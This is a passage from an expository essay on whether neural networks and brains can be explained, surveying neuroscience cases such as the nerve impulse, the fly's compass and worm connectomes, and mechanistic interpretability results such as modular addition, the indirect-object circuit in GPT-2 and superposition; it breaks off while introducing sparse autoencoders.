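A computer can try to shorten the description of a network by rewriting it as simpler parts that together do the same thing. But if the new description is 4,000 bits shorter and relating its parts to human concepts takes 5,000 more bits, the network is harder for people to understand overall. Dividing the network into ever smaller parts doesn't solve the problem either, because the description of the connections between them gets longer.

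Gauderis and colleagues use weak explanatory optimism to argue that shorter descriptions of a network will often be easier to interpret, because the regularities that let a network do its task compactly may be the same ones that people use to understand the task. They prove that if the computer measures length so that a shorter description always has parts that are at least as easy to interpret, compression always improves the explanation by their measure. The proof is sound, but nearly all the difficulty is in finding such a measure of length. The most compact description of a network, such as AlphaGo Zero's short training recipe, can be of little help to someone who wants to understand its moves.

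They also rely on a theorem that any efficiently computable function breaks down into a manageable number of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. The theorem does not guarantee that these simpler functions will mean anything to a person. For example, K3's individual additions and multiplications are already simple functions with two inputs each, and nobody understands K3 by reading them.

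Their formal results do not assume that optimism is true. If a particular network cannot be compressed this way, they say, optimism fails for that network. In practice, as with Kolmogorov complexity, researchers would know only that they had not found such a compression.

### Putting the parts back together

Correct explanations of the parts may still not explain the whole. Suppose someone describes perfectly how the first pocket calculator adds units and how it adds tens, but overlooks the part that connects them by carrying. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so this account gives the wrong total for 45 per cent of sums.

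Kästner and Crook make a similar complaint about much of the research on explaining AI, which they call "divide-and-conquer". Researchers develop separate methods for separate purposes. One method estimates which features of an input mattered most to a particular decision. Another identifies what would have had to be different for a rejected application to succeed. These methods can be useful, but they do not show how the system works as a whole or what it will do in new situations.

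One example is CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Sticking a label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important parts of a picture would have pointed to the label, but wouldn't have explained why the label affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers who studied CLIP's internal organisation found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to text about it. This made the mistake easy to explain and allowed the researchers to predict similar ones.

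As a remedy, Kästner and Crook propose coordinating the work. Researchers should decompose the system, localise each activity, test rival hypotheses with several methods, and then rebuild the mechanism from the parts they have identified, a step called recomposition. Someone who built a calculator from the incomplete description above would discover the missing carry as soon as they tried 27 + 35. Gauderis and colleagues likewise require that explanations of the parts and of how they connect be enough to recover the behaviour of the whole.

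Kästner and Crook admit that this takes much more time, money and skill than applying a ready-made method, and may be worth doing only when the stakes are high. They answer the worry about size by arguing that nobody has to examine billions of parameters one by one, because the same patterns recur. Simon made the same point about nature, where organisms build an immense variety of proteins from only twenty kinds of amino acid.

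Their main evidence that the remedy works is a study in which researchers identified a curve-detecting circuit in an image network, then built an artificial version by setting its weights by hand. The copy responded to images much as the original did. This is a demanding test of the explanation of that circuit, but the circuit lies within the network's first five layers. To explain how the network recognises a whole object, researchers would also have to work out what the later layers do with the curves.

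## What neuroscience has explained

One of the hardest tests of an explanation is to build a working copy from it, as researchers did with the curve detector. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley passed a similar test in 1952, when they measured the separate currents in a squid's nerve fibre and used them to calculate the impulse that the fibre sends.

### The nerve impulse

The inside of a resting nerve fibre is about 65 millivolts more negative than the outside. During an impulse, the voltage rises sharply and falls back within a few thousandths of a second, and this change travels along the fibre. Kenneth Cole and Howard Curtis found in 1939 that the fibre's membrane conducts electricity better during an impulse, but according to *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*, they did not identify what carried the current.

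The nerve impulse is hard to analyse because the voltage and the currents change each other. Hodgkin and Huxley broke this loop with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage at a chosen value and records the current needed to keep it there. They used the squid's giant fibre, which can be up to a millimetre wide and so has room for the wires. The clamp let them measure how the sodium and potassium currents responded to one fixed voltage after another.

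After a jump in voltage the currents rose slowly at first and then faster, but when the voltage returned they fell without any delay. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* describes how Hodgkin and Huxley accounted for this. They assumed that several charged particles in the membrane must all move into position before ions can pass, and that the flow stops if any one of them moves back. For potassium they settled on four particles. If each is in position with probability n, all four are in position with probability n⁴:

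potassium current = g × n⁴ × (V − E)

Here g is the greatest possible conductance, V is the voltage, and E is the voltage at which the potassium current would stop. When n has risen to 0.3, n⁴ is still below 0.01, so the current starts late. When n halves, n⁴ falls to a sixteenth of its value, so the current stops quickly. The sodium equation is similar but has an extra factor that shuts the current off after a moment.

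Huxley then used a hand-cranked calculator to work out how the fibre would behave if its voltage were free to change. The calculated impulse had the right shape and threshold, and the fibre needed a realistic pause before it could fire again. The impulse travelled at 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 in the real fibre. These were predictions, because Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted their equations to measurements made under the clamp, which prevents impulses.

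Their explanation was partial. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that none of their papers mentions ion channels, the proteins that let ions through the membrane. The four particles were a good guess, since biologists later found that the potassium channel has four matching parts, each with its own voltage sensor. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* notes that the equations also treat the impulse as purely electrical, although a real nerve warms and swells very slightly when an impulse passes.

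An explanation can succeed at one level while the level below it is still unknown. Physiologists could predict nerve impulses accurately for decades before anyone knew what the proteins involved looked like. Botond Roska thought that researchers who understood a neural circuit would still have to study each gene and protein.

### The fly's compass

It is possible to understand how neurons fire without understanding what a group of them computes, just as it is possible to understand how a transistor works without understanding a spreadsheet. One of the best-explained computations deep inside a brain is how a fruit fly keeps track of the direction it is facing.

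The theory came from work on rats, which have cells that fire when the animal faces a particular way. In the 1990s theorists proposed that such cells form a ring attractor. Each neuron in the ring has a preferred direction, excites neurons with similar preferences and inhibits the others. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use this rule for the connection between two neurons whose preferred directions differ by an angle d:

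strength = J₁ + J₂ × cos(d)

Suppose six neurons are spaced 60 degrees apart in a ring, J₁ is −1 and J₂ is 4. Each neuron affects its two neighbours with strength +1, the next two with −3 and the one opposite with −5. Active neighbours therefore keep each other active and silence the rest. The activity settles into a single "bump", whose position represents the animal's heading. Two further rings, one for left turns and one for right, push the bump round when the animal turns.

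Nobody has been able to measure how these cells connect to one another in a rat, but in flies the neurons form a real ring. For *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman fixed a fly's head in place and let it walk on a floating ball, surrounded by a screen showing a scene that turned as the fly did. They imaged neurons whose branches fill a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. A bump of activity about 80 degrees wide moved around the doughnut as the scene turned. Showing the fly two identical stripes still produced only one bump, so the ring was not simply a map of what the fly saw. In darkness the bump followed the fly's own turns, with errors that grew over time. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes stayed in place for more than 30 seconds.

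Given those observations, the neurons could still have been copying a signal from elsewhere. To test this, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used flies whose ring neurons respond to laser light and created a second bump in a different part of the ring. The original bump faded. After they switched off the laser, the artificial bump settled at a natural size, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly. If the neurons had only competed, with no special links between neighbours, bumps should sometimes have vanished and reappeared far away.

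The same experiments helped researchers distinguish between two kinds of ring. If excitation spreads widely, making the bump jump to the far side of the ring should take a stronger stimulus than making it jump a quarter of the way round. If excitation reaches only close neighbours, the distance should not matter. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in the laser power required, which favours short-range excitation. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman calls the circuit "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

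Other researchers tested the theory's account of turning. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) reports that flies need a set of shifting neurons to track their heading in the dark, and that stimulating these neurons moves the bump by a predictable amount. Researchers later traced the wiring of the whole region, and *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* describes how several types of neuron interact to produce the ring's behaviour.

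Noorman and colleagues proved that a small ring of neurons can hold any heading if its excitation has exactly the right strength. A ring of N neurons has N − 3 such strengths, so a ring of six has three. Theorists had expected an accurate compass to need many neurons, because in a small ring the bump should slide towards a few favoured positions, but Noorman and colleagues found no sign of this in their data from walking flies. However, a small ring is sensitive to noise and to slight errors in tuning, which raises the question of how a fly keeps its ring so well tuned.

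The account also leaves much of the fly's behaviour unexplained. Kim and colleagues sometimes saw the bump change size when a fly started or stopped flying, but they could not identify why. The account also doesn't explain how a fly that knows which way it is facing decides where to go.

### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986. A small brain and a full map of its connections have not been enough for researchers to understand the worm fully.

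The diagram does support some predictions. In 2017 Gang Yan and colleagues used it to calculate which neurons the worm needs to control its muscles. They predicted a role for a neuron called PDB, which nobody had connected with movement. They also predicted that within one family of neurons, killing DD4 or DD5 would disturb the worm's movement but killing DD2 or DD3 would not. When they destroyed these cells with a laser, the results matched their predictions.

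The wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* poorly predicts how activity spreads through its brain. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head, and 1,310 met their strict standard for a reliable response. They then compared the results with a simulation based on the wiring diagram. Pairs with a large response in the simulation tended to respond more strongly in the worm. But over all pairs, R², a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero. This means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate than the simulation.

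One reason is that a wiring diagram does not show how strong a connection is, and does not always show whether it excites or inhibits. Randi and colleagues chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any new connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

Another reason is that neurons release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch. When Randi and colleagues stimulated a neuron called RID, three types of neuron responded strongly, although RID has no direct connection to them. In mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals normally, the responses were weak or absent. Fifty-three pairs of neurons seemed to communicate only this way. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of this "wireless" signalling, which the 1986 diagram could not include.

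The simulation may have caused some of the mismatch, because it relied on assumptions about how fast neurons respond. The worms were also not quite normal, since the genetic changes that made them respond to light slowed their crawling to about a fifth of the usual speed or less. The experiment shows how much information the wiring diagram lacks, which is a practical barrier. The map of measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. The map records the strength, sign and timing of each response, but not the path the signal took between the two neurons.

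### Many ways to make one rhythm

A cluster of about thirty neurons controls the stomach muscles of lobsters and crabs. In one of its circuits, three groups of cells fire in turn, repeating the sequence about once a second. Eve Marder and others have studied this circuit for decades and know which cells connect, which connections inhibit and what rhythm the circuit should produce. They have much of the information about it that is missing for the worm.

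In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated a version of the circuit with three cells and seven synapses. They combined 150 sets of model cells with 135,000 sets of synapse strengths to make 20,250,000 circuits. About 450,000 of them, or 2.2 per cent, produced a rhythm within the range biologists had measured in real animals. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) describes the percentage as less striking than the range of synapse strengths, which spans a factor of about a hundred.

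Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when different settings of the parts give the same behaviour. Ramaswamy's degenerate circuits were a narrower case, in which different sets of neurons in one brain could each produce a behaviour alone. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a group of simulated circuits that all had the same firing order and similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters each covered more than 94 per cent of the allowed range. In 2006 David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Marder found that the conductances of the same identified neuron differed two- to fourfold between real crabs.

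This variation makes averages misleading. Suppose the rhythm is right whenever two parameters multiply to 1. One crab has 0.1 and 10, and another has 10 and 0.1. Both parameters average 5.05, and 5.05 times 5.05 is about 25.5, so a crab with the average values would have the wrong rhythm. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues showed in 2002 that a model neuron built from average measurements can fail in this way.

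The same example suggests how to make sense of the variation, since the two crabs have different parameters but the same product. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) finds that in a three-cell model with twenty parameters, some combinations of parameters can vary 100,000 times as much as others with the same effect on the rhythm. A biologist who knew the sensitive combinations could ignore most of the remaining variation, much as a physicist ignores the motions of individual molecules.

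That works only while conditions stay the same. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that disturbing seemingly identical circuits can reveal differences between them. When Marder's group warmed the stomach neurons of crabs, their rhythm sped up but kept its pattern over a wide range of temperatures. At extreme temperatures, it broke down in ways that differed between animals. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) likewise describes such neurons' responses to identical changes as highly variable and unpredictable.

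Biologists can explain how stomach circuits of this kind produce a rhythm, but they cannot predict when a particular crab's rhythm will fail without measuring that crab. Hayek's "explanation of the principle" fits this case well. The remaining work is measurement, which does not require understanding anything beyond human comprehension.

Even in such a well-studied field, how many parts a circuit needs can depend on how researchers define the behaviour. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* describes a 2026 model by Cattaert and colleagues, in which 12 neurons and 30 synapses drive a pair of simulated muscles. A much smaller version of the circuit can produce the right movement, but only the full circuit can also produce the muscles' normal three-phase pattern of activity.

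### Testing the methods on a computer chip

Neuroscientists rarely know whether their methods have found the right explanation, because nobody knows the right one. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers, as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

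A good explanation of this chip would be that it reads an instruction, decodes it, performs an operation such as adding two stored numbers, stores the result and moves on to the next instruction. Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring diagram and a record of every transistor's activity, and they could disable any part.

They first removed each transistor in turn. In 1,565 cases all three games still started, and in 1,560 cases none did. The other 385 transistors stopped one or two of the games. A careless researcher might announce the discovery of a Donkey Kong transistor, but these transistors only do simple jobs, such as helping to add, that one game happens to need at that point and another doesn't. The other methods did little better:

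| Method | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors strongly "prefer" certain brightnesses | The examples examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Look for correlations among 64 transistors | Very weak between pairs, strong across the group | Simple switches are enough to produce the pattern |
| Average the activity in each region | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
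| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future | Some real influences between regions | It also missed real influences |
| Summarise all the activity as six signals | Some match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | This says little about how the chip processes information |

The weak pairwise correlations in the chip look much like those that maximum-entropy models captured in the retina. Because a chip and a retina work differently, it is risky to read too much into such patterns.

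*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that comparing brains to computer chips is unfair to brains. Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate, so that the same chip can run any game and transistor designers don't have to consider a particular one, such as Donkey Kong. Looking for links between single transistors and what appears on the screen is therefore pointless. Evolution and learning, however, adjust a brain's parts gradually and together, according to how well the whole animal does, which may tie those parts more closely to the outside world. The essay's examples of such ties include neurons that respond to pictures of a particular person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, and experiments that erase specific memories in animals.

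These examples show that recording and stimulating neurons can reveal more about a brain than about the chip. But the essay offers its explanation for the difference as a guess, and its author agrees that such findings are not a thorough mechanistic account. Finding a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston, for example, does not explain how the brain recognises her.

Jonas and Kording themselves note that brains differ from processors in many ways, and that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a whole game. They also write that if someone could guess the right structure, it would be fairly easy to test. Kim and colleagues had such a guess to test in the fly's compass, because theorists had already described what a ring attractor should do. The methods Jonas and Kording used on the chip did not start from a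 hypothesis of this kind.

The chip also can't be an example of something too complex to understand, because people do understand it. The experiment is good evidence that more data alone will not produce an explanation, but it gives no reason to think that an explanation doesn't exist.

### Wiring diagrams of flies and mice

The worm was once the only adult animal with a complete map of its brain, but the fruit fly now has one too. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of a female fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In 2025 another group released a single map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons.

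Models built on such maps have predicted more than research on the worm might suggest. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network with the real connections between 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. The map did not give the properties of individual neurons and synapses, so they adjusted these until the network could detect motion. They never fitted it to recordings from neurons, yet its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Assuming that these cells detect motion made up for much of the information missing from the map.

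Philip Shiu and colleagues used a cruder method in the same year, simulating the whole fly brain with the same simple firing rule for every neuron. When they activated the neurons that sense sugar, the simulation correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that the fly needs to begin feeding. Feeding suits this approach because it begins with known sensory cells and ends with known motor neurons. The simulation is much less likely to be right about behaviour that depends on the fly's memories or on chemicals spreading between cells.

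Researchers can also use a wiring map to suggest what unfamiliar neurons do. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicts from connections alone that six types of cell respond to the orientation of edges and help the fly see shapes. He offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* presents a simplified model of the fly's brain based on its wiring. In the model, activity divides into small groups of neurons, and stimulating one group has little effect outside it, even though short paths connect almost any two neurons in the brain. A brain like this would be nearly decomposable, and researchers could study many of its circuits separately. According to the paper, experiments on living flies are needed to find out whether real fly brains work this way.

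Even a perfect wiring diagram may not determine what a brain does. In 2025 Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied pairs of simulated networks with identical connections but different properties in the individual neurons, and the two networks often behaved quite differently. But when they combined the wiring diagram with recordings from a small number of neurons, they could often predict the activity of the rest.

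The largest data set of that kind comes from the MICrONS project, which in 2025 published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Before cutting up the tissue, the researchers had recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. They found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other, even across visual areas.

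Eric Wang and colleagues used recordings from several mice to train an artificial network that predicts how neurons in the visual cortex respond to videos. It also worked on kinds of image that weren't in its training data, such as moving dots, and they could adapt it to a new mouse with little extra data. Its predictions are impressive, but a neuroscientist who wants a mechanism still has to explain how the network itself works. The network is at least easier to experiment on than a brain, because the tests don't require a mouse.

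### The Human Brain Project

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that researchers could build a detailed model of a human brain within ten years. The European Union began funding the Human Brain Project in 2013, and the project's most famous goal was to simulate the whole brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and management. The project changed its leadership and focused more on shared tools and data.

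The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million, without simulating a human brain in cellular detail. It produced a three-dimensional atlas of the brain, computing services that other researchers can use, and personalised models to help surgeons locate the source of a patient's epileptic seizures. In 2015, Henry Markram's separate Blue Brain Project published a simulation of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons, while the human brain has nearly three million times as many.

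The shortfall is weak evidence for a barrier in principle, because the goal was out of reach for more ordinary reasons. Nobody had, or has, a wiring diagram of a human brain, and the Blue Brain researchers had to infer most of their synapses from general rules. If hundreds of thousands of versions of the three-cell stomach circuit can produce the right rhythm, a simulated cortex could show realistic activity and still be wrong about most of its parts.

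The project also had no particular behaviour that its simulated brain was supposed to reproduce. Hodgkin and Huxley could check the impulse their model produced against a real one, but a simulation of a whole brain has no such obvious test. Even a perfect copy would not have been an explanation, as Arjun Bharioke said of brain replicas in general. Park was right to treat the project as a warning against copying a system in the hope that understanding will follow, but it was a badly designed test of whether people can understand brains.

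### Size, wiring and function

These successes depended only partly on small size. The fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, yet biologists understand the fly's compass better than they understand how the worm's brain works as a whole. They could explain the compass without explaining the rest of the fly because the rest affects the compass mainly through a few kinds of signal. Small brains do have practical advantages. Jayaraman's group could image all the compass neurons at once and find the same types of neuron in every fly. Hodgkin and Huxley, however, needed a nerve fibre large enough to put wires in.

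Wiring diagrams helped, but some of the most important discoveries came before them. Hodgkin and Huxley worked on a single fibre and needed no diagram. Kim and colleagues knew roughly how the compass neurons were arranged, but they tested the ring theory four years before the detailed map of the region appeared. Others later used the map to check which cells could carry out each part of the theory. Even a complete diagram can leave researchers without an explanation, as it did for the worm and the computer chip.

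Having a well-defined function to explain helped researchers most. Hodgkin and Huxley had to account for a voltage that rises and falls, and the fly's compass has to represent one angle, so in both cases researchers could say in advance what a correct explanation would predict. Adding a function also made the model of the fly's visual system work, where the wiring map alone did not predict the cells' properties.

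We can learn only so much about the rest of the brain from these successes, because scientists naturally begin with functions they can define, and these may be the easiest to explain. An angle goes round in a circle, so theorists could guess that a ring of neurons might represent it. Nobody has a comparable description of what a person does when understanding a sentence, so even with the complete wiring of a human brain, researchers would not yet know what pattern to look for.

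## What has been explained inside artificial networks

Neuroscientists have to study the functions that evolution happened to produce, but interpretability researchers can choose a function they understand and train a network to perform it. They can also record every activation, change any of them and repeat a run exactly. Randi and colleagues had to combine measurements from 113 worms. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, and needed only one run on a question to measure the direct effect of every head on the model's answer.

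Researchers can run some control experiments on artificial networks that would be impossible in a living brain. One such experiment tested saliency maps, which are pictures meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. AI Frontiers cites a 2020 finding that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. The maps therefore revealed little about what those layers had learned.

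This access lets researchers reject wrong explanations easily, but it doesn't make the network simpler, and they still have to find the right explanation. Jonas and Kording could record and disable every transistor in the chip they studied, yet they learned little about how it worked from standard methods. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit can be infeasible even with complete access. The most thorough explanations so far are of networks small enough for one person to analyze by hand.

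### A network that adds by turning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add modulo 113, which means counting starts again from 0 after 112, so 50 + 80 gives 17 instead of 130. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 hidden units. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and at first it only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

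Nobody told the network how to add. Nanda and colleagues found that it places numbers on a circle and adds them by turning. One of the rates at which it turns, or frequencies, is 14/113 of a full turn for each unit. The sum of 50 and 80 then works like this:

1. **Turn each number into an angle.** Fifty steps make 700/113 turns, which is six whole turns and another 22/113, or about 70 degrees. Eighty steps end at about 328 degrees. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
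2. **Add the angles.** A school formula gives the cosine of the total: cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B. Here that is 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53), or about 0.79. A similar formula gives the sine. Together they describe an angle of about 38 degrees.
3. **Compare every possible answer.** For each number from 0 to 112, the network turns back by that number's own angle and takes the cosine of what remains. The angle for 17 is also 38 degrees, so nothing remains, and 17 gets the highest possible score, cos 0 = 1.

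One frequency is not enough to pick out the answer reliably. The angle for 25 is only about 3 degrees from the angle for the correct answer, 17, so 25 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for 17. The network therefore uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the number 25 is about 172 degrees away and scores −0.99. If all five counted equally, 17 would score 5 in total and 25 only about 1.4.

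Nanda and colleagues suspected that the network used this method because they saw regular waves in its weights and activations, and they then tested the idea by changing the network. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity. Replacing these units' activations with the formula's values raised the network's error by only 3 per cent and did not affect its accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores seriously harmed performance, but removing every frequency except these five cut the error by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines made the network perform worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

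Knowing the mechanism also helped explain why the network improved suddenly during training. Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier versions of the network and measured how much each relied on the five frequencies. The circuit had formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on new sums hardly changed. Performance jumped afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. The researchers still could not predict when such a jump would happen.

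This is about as close to a full explanation as anyone has come for a trained network, and there are few enough inputs to check them all. It is still incomplete, because the five frequencies account for only 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores and 79 hidden units fit the formula less well. What the explanation leaves out slightly hurts the network's performance. Someone who only wants to know how the network adds can therefore ignore these remaining details, but they are needed to derive its exact confidence in every answer.

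### Other ways to do the same sum

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock, and reports that similar networks often learn a different one, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint always lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum of the angles. But if the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is the centre itself and gives no direction, so one frequency can't handle every sum. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza side by side, and some find more complicated solutions. A small change in the network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it from one method to the other.

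*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. If so, explaining one such network teaches researchers something about all of them, but they would still have to look inside a particular network to find out which version it uses and how it might fail.

Multiplication modulo a prime number seemed to be harder to explain. Networks learn to do it, but earlier researchers found every frequency in the weights instead of just a few, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent mess to the way researchers had analysed the network. Arithmetic modulo 7 shows the idea. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

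| Power of 3 | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value modulo 7** | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

If we keep only the remainder after dividing by 7, 3² is 2 and 3³ is 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5. When researchers relabel each number by its exponent, multiplication becomes addition, and they again find a few clear frequencies in the network.

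The network is an excellent small example for people who hope that large networks will become understandable under the right description. It looked complicated for several years only because researchers described it in the wrong terms. Mathematicians had known the right terms for centuries, but for most of what a language model does, nobody has a ready-made theory to try.

### Who gets the drink

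In 2022 researchers moved from toy tasks to one that an ordinary language model had learned from text. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in more than 99 per cent of such sentences. One simple way to choose the correct name is to list the names, drop any that occur twice and output the one left.

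Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's answer. They replaced the signals along one route through the model with signals from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the preference for "Mary" fell. They found a circuit of 26 of the 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use this information to make later heads attend less to "John", and the last group, called name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. To check that name movers copy, the researchers fed them names. The same name was among their five most likely outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

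The model's computation was also more complicated than the simple method. Two heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads compensated. The researchers suspect this compensation comes from a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

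On its own, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. But removing heads from a good circuit should also have the same effect as removing them from the full model. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads for which the effects differed, and found gaps as large as 87 per cent of the original preference. So the circuit leaves out something that the model can use. It also leaves out what the model's other main components, the multi-layer perceptrons, do, although GPT-2 small cannot do the task if all of them after the first layer are disabled.

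The explanation correctly predicted the kind of mistake the model would make on new sentences, though not how often. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, it should make mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, and the model wrongly preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, it made this mistake only 0.4 per cent of the time. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they did not fully understand what happened inside the model when it processed them.

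This circuit is now so well known that it makes a poor test for automated research. An AI agent that appears to rediscover such a circuit may be recalling published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads and refers to earlier publications, though it wrongly credits the original work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

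### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

The same methods work on a model hundreds of times larger. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, which is a separate skill from knowing the answer. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 32 per cent when researchers looked at which answer text it favoured, but only 26 per cent, hardly better than guessing, when it had to choose among A, B, C and D. The full model scored 68 per cent on the letters.

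Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 perceptron layers) that account for 80 per cent of the direct effect in favour of the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. When they copied the activity of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. Some of the heads attend to the letter beside the correct answer and copy it. The researchers could compress the information that each of these heads uses to choose a letter into three dimensions without harming the head's performance.

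Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these dimensions stand for a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work just as well when the labels are random letters such as O, E, B and P. But with random letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the expected improvement. The heads seem to use both a general idea of list position and something specific to A, B, C and D. They wrote out the heads' method as a short piece of code, but warned that its variable names were only roughly right and might mislead anyone trying to predict what the heads would do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

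Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study as evidence that mechanistic interpretability does not scale, since it took months of intensive work and produced only a partial explanation. But it is at least as good evidence against the idea that the methods stop working in big models, because the researchers found the relevant components without much trouble. They had much more difficulty determining exactly what those components represent, and they did not attempt the harder half of the problem, which is explaining how Chinchilla knows which answer is correct.

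### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Artificial networks are hard to understand partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. AI Frontiers mentions a neuron in BERT, a 2018 language model, that seemed to respond to one clear pattern until researchers tested it on a different set of sentences and found a second pattern. The leading explanation for these mixed responses is superposition.

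Superposition lets two units store three features, for example, if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in the feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network then sets negative values to zero, which leaves only A. If A and B are both present, their readings are 0.5 and C's is still zero, so the network identifies the right features with a weaker signal. This works well when few features are present at once. But the first unit responds to all three features, so its behavior is puzzling when studied alone.

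Researchers tried to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. It tries to rebuild each list of activations x from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

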